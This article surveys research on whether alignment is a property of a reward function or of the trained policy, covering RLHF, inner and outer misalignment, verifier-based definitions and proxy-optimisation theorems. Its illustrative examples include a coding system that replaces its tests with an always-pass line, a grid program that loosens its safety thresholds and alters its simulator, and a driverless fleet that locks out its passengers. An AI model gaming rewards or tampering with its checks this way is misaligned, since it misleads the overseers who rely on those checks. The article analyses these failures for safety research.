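# Whether alignment is a property of the reward function or of the optimised policy

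## Reward functions, policies and state sequences

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. A developer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a numerical score to what happens when the system acts. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make high scores more likely. The result is a *policy*, the rule the system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Reinforcement learning shapes part of the behaviour of game-playing programs, some robot controllers and the language models behind chat assistants.

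*Alignment* is the usual word for agreement between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Some researchers call a reward function aligned, meaning roughly that a system that maximised it would behave acceptably. Others call a policy aligned, meaning that it does behave acceptably. The two can differ, since a policy can behave badly under a sound reward function or well under a flawed one.

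### The decision process

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, use a general form of the standard set-up, the partially observed Markov decision process. Time runs in steps from 1 to $T$. At step $i$ the world is in a *state* $s_i$, which includes things the system cannot see. The system receives an *observation* $o_i$, such as a camera image, which depends on the state and on chance. It then takes an *action* $a_i$, and the probabilities of the next state depend on everything that has happened so far.

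The successive states form a *state sequence*, written $\bar{s}$. With the actions included, it is a *trajectory*, $\overline{(s,a)}$. The reward function $R$ takes a whole trajectory and returns one number. Textbook rewards are often sums of small rewards at each step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Scoring whole trajectories covers such sums as well as goals that can't be judged from any single moment, such as finishing quickly.

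Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a robot rewarded for bringing coffee quickly. If someone asks for coffee at time $i$ and gets it at time $j$, the reward is $i - j$, so a four-minute wait scores −4 and a nine-minute wait scores −9. Nothing else about the trajectory affects the reward.

A policy, $\pi(a|o)$, gives the probability of each action for each observation. This definition also covers systems with a memory if the current observation includes everything observed so far. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) instead defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations to a distribution over the next action.

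A policy does not fix what will happen, because the world has a part in it too. Together they fix a probability for every trajectory:

$$P_{\pi}[\overline{(s,a)}] = \prod_{i=1}^{T} P[s_i \mid \overline{(s,a)}_{<i}]\; P[o_i \mid s_i]\; \pi(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The first factor describes how the world moves from one state to the next, given everything that came before. The second describes what the system observes, and the third describes what it does. (Strictly, one also sums over the observations the system might have received.) Training changes only the third factor, but this can change the probability of every trajectory.

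Suppose the coffee robot can go by the corridor, which always takes six minutes, or through the study, which takes three minutes if the door is open and eleven if it is shut, because the robot has to turn back. The door is open three days in four. A policy of always using the corridor puts all its probability on six-minute trajectories and has an expected reward of −6. A policy of always trying the study gives a three-minute trajectory with probability 3/4 and an eleven-minute one with probability 1/4, for an expected reward of −5. If a camera shows the robot the door before it sets off, it can take the study when the door is open and the corridor otherwise, which raises the expected reward to −3.75.

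The training objective is to find the policy with the highest expected reward:

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\overline{(s,a)} \sim P_{\pi}}\left[R(\overline{(s,a)})\right]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the class of available policies, for instance all the possible weight settings of a particular neural network. The best achievable result depends on which policies $\Pi$ contains. Without the camera, no policy in $\Pi$ can depend on the door, so the best available result is −5.

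### The reward, its best policy and the trained policy

This notation distinguishes three things that people often confuse. The reward as written, $i - j$, exists before any training. An optimal policy for that reward is a mathematical object, which the reward determines only in combination with the dynamics of the world and the class $\Pi$. The policy that training produces is whatever the algorithm has reached after a finite number of trials.

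Suppose the study door was open throughout the robot's training. "Always take the study" and "check the door first" then both earned −3, which was optimal in the training house, and the training data gave no reason to choose one over the other. In a house with the same reward function where the door is shut one day in four, only "check the door first" is optimal. It averages −3.75, while "always take the study" averages −5. An *ε-maximiser* is a policy whose expected reward is within ε of the highest attainable, so in the second house "always take the study" is an ε-maximiser for ε = 1.25 but not for ε = 1.

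Leike and colleagues call this kind of discrepancy the reward-result gap, which they define as the difference between the reward supplied and the reward that an observer with a perfect method of inference would infer from the policy's behaviour. Most of the causes they list are mundane, such as rewards that come too rarely to learn from, badly chosen training settings, too little exploration, or a change in the situations the system meets. More computing power would not remove all of these. Even provably Bayes-optimal agents, which make the best use of their prior beliefs and evidence, can fail to converge on the optimal policy because they explore too little.

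There is also a mechanical reason to distinguish the reward function from the trained policy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) observes that once training has finished, the learned algorithm's output no longer depends on the objective used to select it. Deleting the reward function would not change how the robot behaves. The reward did shape that behaviour, because training selected it for scoring well, but the selection took place on the situations that came up in training.

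### Rewards learned from human comparisons

Nobody can write a formula like $i - j$ for the helpfulness of an answer, so developers of language models often learn the reward from people's judgements. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a language model, the policy is its distribution over outputs, $\pi(y|x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. Lambert describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which response they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Usually the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action. The response does not determine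 the next prompt, so the trajectory has only one step.

The reward model is often itself a pretrained language model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), developers commonly remove its final output layer and put in one that returns a single number. They then fit that number, $r(x,y)$, to the comparisons by assuming that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is

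$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. A reward model's score therefore has no absolute meaning, and no score marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses.

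The last stage does not maximise the learned reward alone. It subtracts a penalty for moving away from the model's starting point, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, with a coefficient $\beta$ that sets how heavily the distance counts. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the policy that is optimal for this combined objective:

$$\pi^{\star}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

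If two responses were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy with $\beta = 1$ produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is about 22,000. The divisor $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible response, and there are far too many to compute it. Developers therefore approximate the optimal policy with algorithms that sample responses and adjust the weights a little at a time. The resulting model, which users talk to, may or may not be close to the optimal policy.

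Developers now supplement learned rewards in this training with rewards that a program can verify, for instance by checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Lambert treats human feedback as one component of a longer process.

### Two places where things go wrong

A mismatch can arise between *human evaluation* and the reward, or between the reward and the policy. Human evaluation, the standard for judging the reward, is the judgement people would make of a state sequence, whether or not anyone has written it down. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues formalise part of it as an alignment verifier, a function that marks each state sequence as acceptable or not.

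*Outer misalignment* means that the reward is wrong. The person who asked for coffee presumably also cares about the toddler playing in the study. The reward $i - j$ gives the toddler no weight, so a robot that knocks the child over and arrives in two minutes scores higher than one that steers round the child and takes three. The post *Reward Function Design* cites a programming case in which a system rewarded for code that passes its tests also earns full reward if it replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. Better training does not fix such failures. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that they can persist with no estimation or optimisation error, because even a perfect optimiser will neglect a requirement if the objective barely penalises violating it. The paper gives as an exception the task of proving a precisely stated theorem,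 where a sound proof checker decides success and the criterion therefore matches the desired outcome.

*Inner misalignment* occurs when a policy does not pursue the reward it was given. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may reliably go to the red objects. The reward was what the designers wanted, and the agent still navigates mazes well. That competence distinguishes this failure from clumsiness, such as the coffee robot walking up to a shut door. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require competence in their definition, where the learned program *competently* pursues an undesired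 goal, doing well in training and badly in new situations.

Researchers use the terms inner and outer alignment differently. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced them, reserved inner alignment for learned systems that themselves search through options according to an internal objective. *Reward Function Design* defines inner misalignment as the gap between the reward and the system's learned estimate of how good a plan is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, instead uses the terms specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and attributes the second to a specification that leaves too much open. That explanation needs care in the maze example, because the reward left nothing open. It was 0 for a red object that was not a door, but the training mazes did not distinguish the two goals. The broad usage is the most convenient because it requires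 no view about what happens inside the network. It defines outer misalignment as a gap between human evaluation and the reward, and inner misalignment as a gap between the reward and the policy.

### The question

The claim that a system trained by reinforcement learning is aligned could be about the reward function $R$, in which case one could settle it before training, or about the trained policy $\pi$ and the distribution $P_\pi$ that it produces. If these are distinct claims, how much can we infer about one from the truth of the other?

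The literature gives both answers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first state the alignment problem as determining whether a *reward function* is aligned. For Leike and colleagues, a solution to the problem is a *policy* whose behaviour accords with the user's intentions. The first answer also involves policies. Hubinger's later post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020) counts an objective as outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it, given perfect training and unlimited data, are aligned in what they aim at. Applying this test to a reward function means considering ideal policies that training may never produce.

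The answer affects what a developer should inspect, and when. A developer can inspect a reward before training, before a mistake does any harm, and if alignment belonged to the reward, one inspection would be enough for every system trained on it. Testers can examine a policy only after it has been trained, and only in the situations they think to try. Inspecting the reward is less useful when the reward is a neural network, which nobody can read the way one reads $i - j$. It is less useful still with direct preference optimisation, a method that Zeng and colleagues describe, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons and leaves the reward implicit in the resulting policy. Even when the reward is easy to inspect, the policy determines whether the robot carries a cup through the study, so a developer who has checked only the reward has not yet examined what controls the robot's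 behaviour.

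## Formal definitions of the gap between reward and human evaluation

A reward function can only be wrong relative to some standard. Here the standard is human evaluation, which nobody has fully specified, so a formal definition of the gap has to start from a simplified version of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider only whether people would find a course of events acceptable, and from this they define an aligned reward function in three steps.

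### From a verifier to an aligned objective

The starting point is the alignment verifier. If $S^*$ stands for the set of all state sequences, the verifier is a function

$$R_a: S^* \to \{0,1\}$$

that returns 1 for a sequence that accords with human interests and 0 for one that does not. In the coffee robot's house, it would return 0 for any sequence in which the robot knocks the toddler over. It would return 1 for a three-minute delivery and also for a nine-minute one, because it does not grade acceptable sequences. The verifier need not exist as a program. If it did, a developer could simply add it to the reward as a heavy penalty. The difficulty, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues see it, is that people often have an intuitive notion of the verifier but cannot easily turn it into efficient code.

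A policy can lead to many different sequences, some likelier than others, so the next definition extends the verdict to distributions. A distribution $P$ over state sequences is *δ-aligned* if

$$P[R_a(\bar{s}) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 0.001, at most one sequence in a thousand may be unacceptable. The length of a sequence affects how strict this limit is. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident each day, independently of other days, and the verifier rejects any sequence that contains an accident. The chance of an accident in a year is then about 3.6%, so the policy meets the limit if a sequence lasts a day but not if it lasts a year.

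The last definition brings in the reward. A reward function $R$ is an *(ε, δ)-aligned objective* if every ε-maximiser produces a δ-aligned distribution over state sequences. Written out, for every policy $\pi$ in the available class $\Pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_\pi}[R] \ge \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{P_{\pi'}}[R] - \epsilon \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P_\pi[R_a(\bar{s}) = 1] \ge 1 - \delta$$

($P_\pi$ covers actions as well as states, so one first adds together the probabilities of all trajectories that have the same states.)

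Raising δ makes the requirement easier to meet, because it permits more unacceptable sequences. Raising ε makes it harder, because more policies then count as near-maximisers and every one of them has to pass. With ε = 0, only the optimal policies have to pass. If ε is as large as the difference between the best and worst attainable rewards, every policy in $\Pi$ has to pass, and the reward no longer makes any difference. ε can be read as an allowance for imperfect training. A developer who expects training to get within 0.1 of the maximum needs a reward for which every policy within 0.1 of the maximum is acceptable. The value of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward, since multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the corresponding ε by ten.

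Under this definition, alignment is a property of the reward, but it cannot be determined from the reward alone. The near-optimal policies also depend on the world and on $\Pi$, and whether they are acceptable depends on the verifier. The coffee reward $i - j$ might be aligned in a house without children and misaligned in a house with them. Strictly speaking, the definition describes a relation between a reward, a world, a class of policies and a human standard. It does not refer to the policy that training produces, except as one of the policies that may fall within ε of the maximum.

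Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues read the earlier literature as using this definition with ε = δ = 0, so that no optimal policy may lead to catastrophe. This condition allows no risk, a standard few useful machines could meet. But it does not constrain policies that fall even slightly short of the optimum, which probably include most trained policies.

### A driverless fleet

The same paper describes a company that has deployed millions of driverless cars and wants to improve them by reinforcement learning. Its reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

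$$R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$$

The safety part $R_s$ is −1 if there is an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness part $R_u$ penalises driving below the legal speed, and the comfort part $R_c$ penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The reward has no term for whether people can use the service. The cars could therefore all stop, let their passengers out, lock their doors and drive off along the motorway, and they would incur no penalty while they drove smoothly at exactly the legal speed without accidents.

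An invented version with only three available policies shows how the definition applies here. Carry takes passengers where they want to go, Empty locks them out and drives around without them, and Park leaves the cars standing. The first reward in the table is the original, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the second also rewards completed journeys.

| Policy | Expected first reward | Expected second reward | Probability of an unacceptable sequence |
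|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| Empty | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Park | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 |

Under the first reward, Empty has the highest score, so it is an ε-maximiser for every ε, including zero. All its sequences are unacceptable, so the reward fails for any δ below 1. Carry, a perfectly good policy, scores only 0.05 lower, but the reward still fails if ε is raised to 0.05, because that adds Carry to the policies that must pass without removing Empty.

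Under the second reward, Carry scores highest and Empty is next, 0.6 behind. For any ε below 0.6, Carry is the only ε-maximiser, and its 0.0001 probability of an unacceptable sequence is within the limit of δ = 0.001, so the reward passes. At ε = 0.6, Empty also becomes an ε-maximiser and the reward fails.

That margin depends on the class containing no policies between Carry and Empty. Suppose it also contains policies that choose randomly at the start of each sequence, driving empty with probability $q$ and carrying passengers otherwise. Such a policy has an expected second reward of $0.90 - 0.6q$ and produces an unacceptable sequence with probability roughly $0.0001 + q$. Once $q$ exceeds 0.0009, the policy breaks the limit, although its expected reward is only about 0.00054 below Carry's. The largest ε for which the second reward passes therefore drops from just under 0.6 to about 0.00054,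 even though the reward, the world and the verifier are unchanged. Neural networks can usually represent many policies between any two others, so a margin calculated from a short list of policies may be far too optimistic.

The example also shows that δ = 0 makes little sense for a car company. Carry occasionally leads to an accident, so no reward under which Carry is optimal can meet that standard. A reward for standing still would be an aligned objective, since the verifier accepts every sequence that Park produces, but it would make the fleet useless.

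A small difference in expected reward can determine which policy is optimal even when people are indifferent to it. In slides about *On the Ethics of Building AI Responsibly*, Shalev-Shwartz describes a robot that earns 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. People do not care whether the cauldron is 99.9% or 100% full, but the robot's reward depends entirely on that difference. If careful pouring fills the cauldron with probability 0.99 and flooding the room fills it for certain, flooding is optimal.

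### Acceptable, useful and catastrophic

Whether the verifier *should* accept the parked fleet depends on what its two values mean, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are not entirely consistent about this. They introduce the verifier as separating valid sequences from catastrophic ones, but then define it as separating sequences that accord with human interests from those that do not. They also say that the runaway fleet is not a catastrophe, but that any human observer would see that it was not aligned. If the verifier should reject pointless sequences, Park should fail too, but if it should reject only catastrophic ones, it is less clear why Empty fails. A function with two values can separate sequences into only two classes, while people want to distinguish at least three, the useful, the useless and the disastrous.

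A graded measure can draw both. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compare a system's expected value to people with two reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is what they would get from a course of events that had nothing to do with their preferences. (Formally, it comes from the simplest probability distribution over state sequences, meaning the one with the shortest program.) Performance $V$ is then *η-catastrophic*, for η between 0 and 1, if

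$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

A robot that knocks over a vase brings value slightly below the baseline, which is bad but catastrophic only for a tiny η. At η = 1, the system has undone everything that made the world better for people than an arbitrary arrangement of its parts. The paper illustrates such an arrangement with the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. If every block took on a random value, the city would almost certainly be gone. The blocks would almost certainly not form a city full of giant spiders either, if that were what the player most detested, so the orthogonal value is terrible but not the worst possible. In a simpler example, people on a grid gradually move towards the squares they like. The baseline there is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less would be at least 0.5-catastrophic.

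On this scale, a newly built fleet that stays parked is roughly at the baseline, apart from what it cost to build. A fleet that carries passengers should be above it, and one that fills the motorways with empty cars is below it. The measure has a disadvantage because it is an average. On the grid's scale, a system with a 99% chance of delivering a value of 10 and a 1% chance of delivering 0 has an expected value of 9.9, which is above the baseline and therefore not catastrophic to any degree. Yet a verifier that rejected the sequences worth 0 would reject ten times as many as δ = 0.001 allows. The average also covers everything the designer is unsure of before starting work, including which policy will result, so it measures the design process rather than a reward or any particular policy.

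### Judging states rather than actions

The reward function in these definitions depends on states and actions, but the verifier takes only states as input. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this involves no loss of generality. That is true if each state records the action that led to it, because the verifier can then take actions into account, but many standard models keep no such record. A language model's response usually counts as an action, so a verifier given only states would receive the prompt without the response, and would have to give a helpful answer and a dangerous one the same verdict. The same paper later proves a theorem about systems that learn from fixed data, and the proof relies on the verifier having no access to the system's outputs.

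The choice of what the state records matters more when people care how a result came about. Suppose a research assistant program returns a correct analysis, which it either worked out or copied from a colleague's private files. If the state records only the finished analysis, no verifier can tell the two cases apart. A state that included access logs and the contents of the program's memory would distinguish them. In some cases, even a complete list of actions might not be enough. A program that states a falsehood by mistake takes the same action as one that states it to deceive, so a person who cares about the difference would need the state to include something about the program's internal workings.

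*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward. A consequentialist reward depends only on the outcome, while a deontological reward evaluates the actions directly, as in training a system to imitate what people do. With a consequentialist reward, a designer can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure cancer, but the system may use a method that nobody would have approved.

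Their example is a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The program loosens the thresholds to reduce outages and alters the simulator so that the software still passes its tests. These changes create a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A verifier given only outage counts and test results would not detect a problem until the blackout happened. A verifier also given the threshold settings and the simulator's code could reject the sequence earlier, even without a separate list of actions. The contents of the state therefore matter more than whether the verifier formally takes actions as an input.

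### Expectations in place of a true reward

The definitions so far use a single model of the world, so they do not represent any mistaken beliefs the person writing the reward may have about it. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) represents these beliefs by giving the person and the machine separate models of the task. The two models have the same states and starting point, but they can differ in which actions are possible and what those actions do.

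In this framework, a person begins with expectations about which states the machine will and will not visit, then chooses a reward that they believe will produce this behaviour. Each expectation has the form $\langle S_e, \mathcal{O}, k \rangle$, where $S_e$ is a set of states, $\mathcal{O}$ is a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and $k$ is a number. The expectation is met when the frequency of visits to $S_e$ stands in relation $\mathcal{O}$ to $k$. Frequency here means discounted occupancy frequency, roughly the share of time that a policy spends in a state, with later time counting for less. For example, $\langle \{s\}, =, 0 \rangle$ means that the machine should never enter state $s$, and $\langle \{s\}, >, 0 \rangle$ means that it should enter $s$ at least sometimes.

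Expectations of the second kind would rule out the parked fleet. If the person expects the cars to visit states in which a passenger has arrived, Park violates that expectation, even though nothing bad ever happens. But a fleet that carried one passenger a year would satisfy "greater than 0", so the person would have to choose a sensible value for $k$. Frequencies also leave out the order of events, which the verifier knows, so a car that opens its doors before stopping may have the same frequencies as one that stops first. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest capturing order by adding to each state a record of what the machine has already done.

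Three definitions then connect expectations to rewards and policies:

- A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the person thinks the machine might choose would meet all the expectations in the person's model.
- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the machine's model violates at least one expectation there.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations in the machine's model.

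The definition of a misspecified reward has the same structure as that of an (ε, δ)-aligned objective with ε = 0, since one bad optimal policy is enough to make the reward misspecified. However, "aligned" now describes the policy rather than the objective.

In the paper's main example, a machine can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The person wants the safe state and believes the left switch leads there, but the right one does. To be human-sufficient, a reward has to make pressing the left switch optimal. The machine, whose model is correct, maximises this reward by pressing the left switch and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favoured the right switch would lead to the safe state, but the person would reject it because they believe that switch leads to the unsafe one.

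This example proves the paper's first theorem, that for some pairs of models and sets of expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The theorem holds even if the person expects only policies that are optimal in their own model, so it doesn't depend on them being bad at predicting what an optimiser will do. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that the notion of a true reward function no longer makes sense in this setting. They say the result rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which treats the reward someone wrote as evidence about the one they intended and looks for a single reward that suits both the intended and actual environments.

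The conclusion seems too strong, at least if a true reward means one that exactly expresses how people evaluate state sequences. The example depends on the framework's rule that a machine receives reward only for taking an action in a state. The machine cannot act in either end state, so only the rewards for pressing switches matter. A reward on whole trajectories, of the kind that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, could assign 1 to ending up in the safe state. Because the person is confused about the switches, they would expect the machine to press left. It would instead press right and reach the safe state, which the person correctly judged to be the good outcome.

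Attaching the reward to states is not always enough. In another invented case, a robot is supposed to visit both the kitchen and the office, and it receives a fixed reward per minute for being in each room. The person believes that the robot will reach the kitchen first and can then either stay or go through a one-way door into the office. In that building, the robot will move on only if the reward for the office is higher. In the real building the order is reversed, so the robot will move on only if the reward for the kitchen is higher. No pair of rewards works in both buildings, so the theorem still holds for ordinary step-by-step rewards on states. But a reward of 1 for having visited both rooms works in both buildings, and so would a step-by-step reward if the states recorded which rooms the robot had already visited.

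The theorem does undermine a more practical idea of the true reward, as a scoring rule that a person writes based on their own picture of the task and that remains right even when that picture is wrong. People do write rewards this way, and they may leave out states they believe to be impossible, such as the robot jumping onto the table, because they see no need to penalise them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines misalignment as arising when an AI system's objectives are misspecified or when people and the system have different information. The switches are a case of the second kind of misalignment, since the reward was correct given what the person believed.

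Mechergui and Sreedharan use the framework to recover expectations from a reward that someone has already written. In the person's model, a state that no optimal policy visits may be one the person wants the machine to avoid, and a state that every optimal policy visits may be a goal. The method searches for a policy in the machine's model that satisfies all these guesses, and asks the user about particular states when it cannot find one. In tests on five kinds of small grid world, it needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average, and under four minutes even on the largest grids. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which asked no questions, produced policies that violated between about 1 and 6 expectations on average. The tests favoured the new method because it had the person's mistaken model from the start and its questions were answered from the correct list of expectations,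 whereas a real user might be unsure or wrong.

### Rewards that leave something out

A person who understood the switches perfectly could still write a bad reward by omitting something, as the fleet's designers omitted the passengers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this kind of mistake in general. In its model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes, and human utility $U$ increases with every one of them. The proxy reward depends on only some of the attributes. Each attribute has a lower limit, and because resources are limited, beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls.

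Their first result is that if optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower limit there. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its limit, the system could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, which would free resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts, so the state would not be the best one for the proxy. In the fleet's case, the omitted attribute is the number of people carried, and its lower limit is zero.

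This need not be a disaster, since people might care very little about the omitted attributes. In the paper's example, a system recommends content to users, and utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100, so utility is highest when each is 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the proxy is the sum of the first two, which are easier to measure. Maximising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at 0, for a total utility of about 14.1. This would be an improvement for a platform that started below 14.1 but a loss for one that started above it.

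A second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is certain. It relies on compactness, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction produces a result that is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually reduces human utility to any given level, provided that the lower limit of some omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem applies to every optimisation process that pushes the proxy towards its highest possible value, even if the system is neither malicious nor badly made.

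*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) accepts the general worry but argues that the model covers too narrow a class of proxies. The model considers only what Neth calls subset proxies, which ignore some of the features people care about. A proxy can also include all the right features but combine them too simply. For example, if people value $\alpha x + \beta y$ and nobody knows the weights, a designer might use $x + y$. A proxy can also measure something that people do not value but that tends to occur with something they do. Neth points out that the result about lower limits can cover this last case, because its proof does not require human utility to increase with the attributes in the proxy. The result does not apply to a proxy that includes every feature with the wrong weights, since such a proxy omits nothing.

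Neth also finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. His example has two non-negative features, $x$ and $y$, and a resource limit of $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. People value $x + y$, but the proxy is $x$ alone. Maximising the proxy leads to $y = 0$ and $x \approx 4.25$, so human utility ends at about 4.25. This is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a gain if it started at (2, 2), where utility was 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot by itself explain why proxy optimisation does harm. The condition also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, which is strange because a limit to how bad things can get does not stop an optimiser from making them worse.

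He proposes to replace compactness with a condition called Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than today's. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), as it should. The condition also connects this model with the alignment verifier. Suppose the verifier accepts only sequences that end in a state at least as good as the one they started from. Given Actual Balance, a system that reaches the proxy's maximum always ends in a worse state, so the proxy cannot be an aligned objective even for ε = 0. The result does not show how soon the harm begins, and a system that stops early may still do some good.

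Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could revise the proxy as the system runs. If the proxy always covers the attributes to which utility is currently most and least sensitive, and the system holds all the others constant, the world converges to a state that is best for people. Neth objects that this requires people to be able to measure every attribute, and its importance, in every state; people who could do that would have little need for a proxy.

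A later paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), studies proxies with wrong weights. These "tradeoff proxies" increase with every attribute that people care about but may exchange one for another at different rates than people would. Optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, but people may like some parts of the frontier much less than others. The paper proves that, if the feasible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy that drives human value down to η or below exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. In its example, a program runs a restaurant where both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction matter. Under one tradeoff proxy, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and abandon satisfaction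 completely.

How much is lost depends on how wrong the weights are. Suppose people value $2a + b$, the proxy is $a + 2b$, and $a$ and $b$ are non-negative with squares that add up to at most 100. The best outcome for people is worth about 22.4 to them, and the proxy's best outcome is worth about 17.9, a loss of about a fifth. A more lopsided proxy could lead to $a = 0$ and $b = 10$, which is worth only 10. The theorem proves that such proxies exist but does not give the probability that training would produce one. Reward models trained on comparisons of whole answers are probably more like tradeoff proxies than subset proxies, since nobody gives them a list of attributes that could be incomplete. For such rewards, checking that every important attribute influences the score would not be enough to show that the reward is aligned.

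## Alignment as a property of the reward function

The usual way to check a reward function is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) calls this the rollout method and argues that it can mislead. A policy may behave badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, and it may behave well even though the reward is wrong. Suppose a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained system goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, a system that maximises the same reward goes to C, which the user likes least.

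The rollout method is also slow, because every change to the reward requires retraining. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) adds that a designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm behaves well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm or that environment. Inspecting the reward before training avoids the retraining and the dependence on one algorithm.

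In one experiment, Gleave and colleagues obtained a good policy alongside a bad reward. The task was to move a point round a wall to a goal in a simulated maze. They used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns a reward from expert demonstrations and trains a policy at the same time. That policy had an average return of −5.43 under the true reward, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained from scratch on the learned reward had a return of −27.3. The learned reward was apparently reasonable for the movements the original policy made and wrong for others, so watching only the original policy would not have revealed the problem.

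How a reward ranks mediocre behaviour also matters if a system learns while in use, because its behaviour will be mediocre for some time. Two rewards might both make safe driving optimal, but if one scores crashing above staying parked, a car that cannot yet drive safely gets more reward under it by setting off and crashing. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checks published driving rewards for such problems without training anything. It estimates the return for a successful drive, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays still. Under one of the rewards, driving scores higher than staying still whenever there is more than one success for every three crashes.

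### When different numbers mean the same thing

Even if the true reward were available, comparing another reward with it number by number would be a poor test of alignment. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a thousand greatly changes its values but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with almost identical values but opposite rankings.

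A less obvious change that preserves the ranking is *potential-based shaping*. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and adds a term to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole trajectory, the potential added on entering each state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and no choice of action can affect it because $s_0$ is the starting state.

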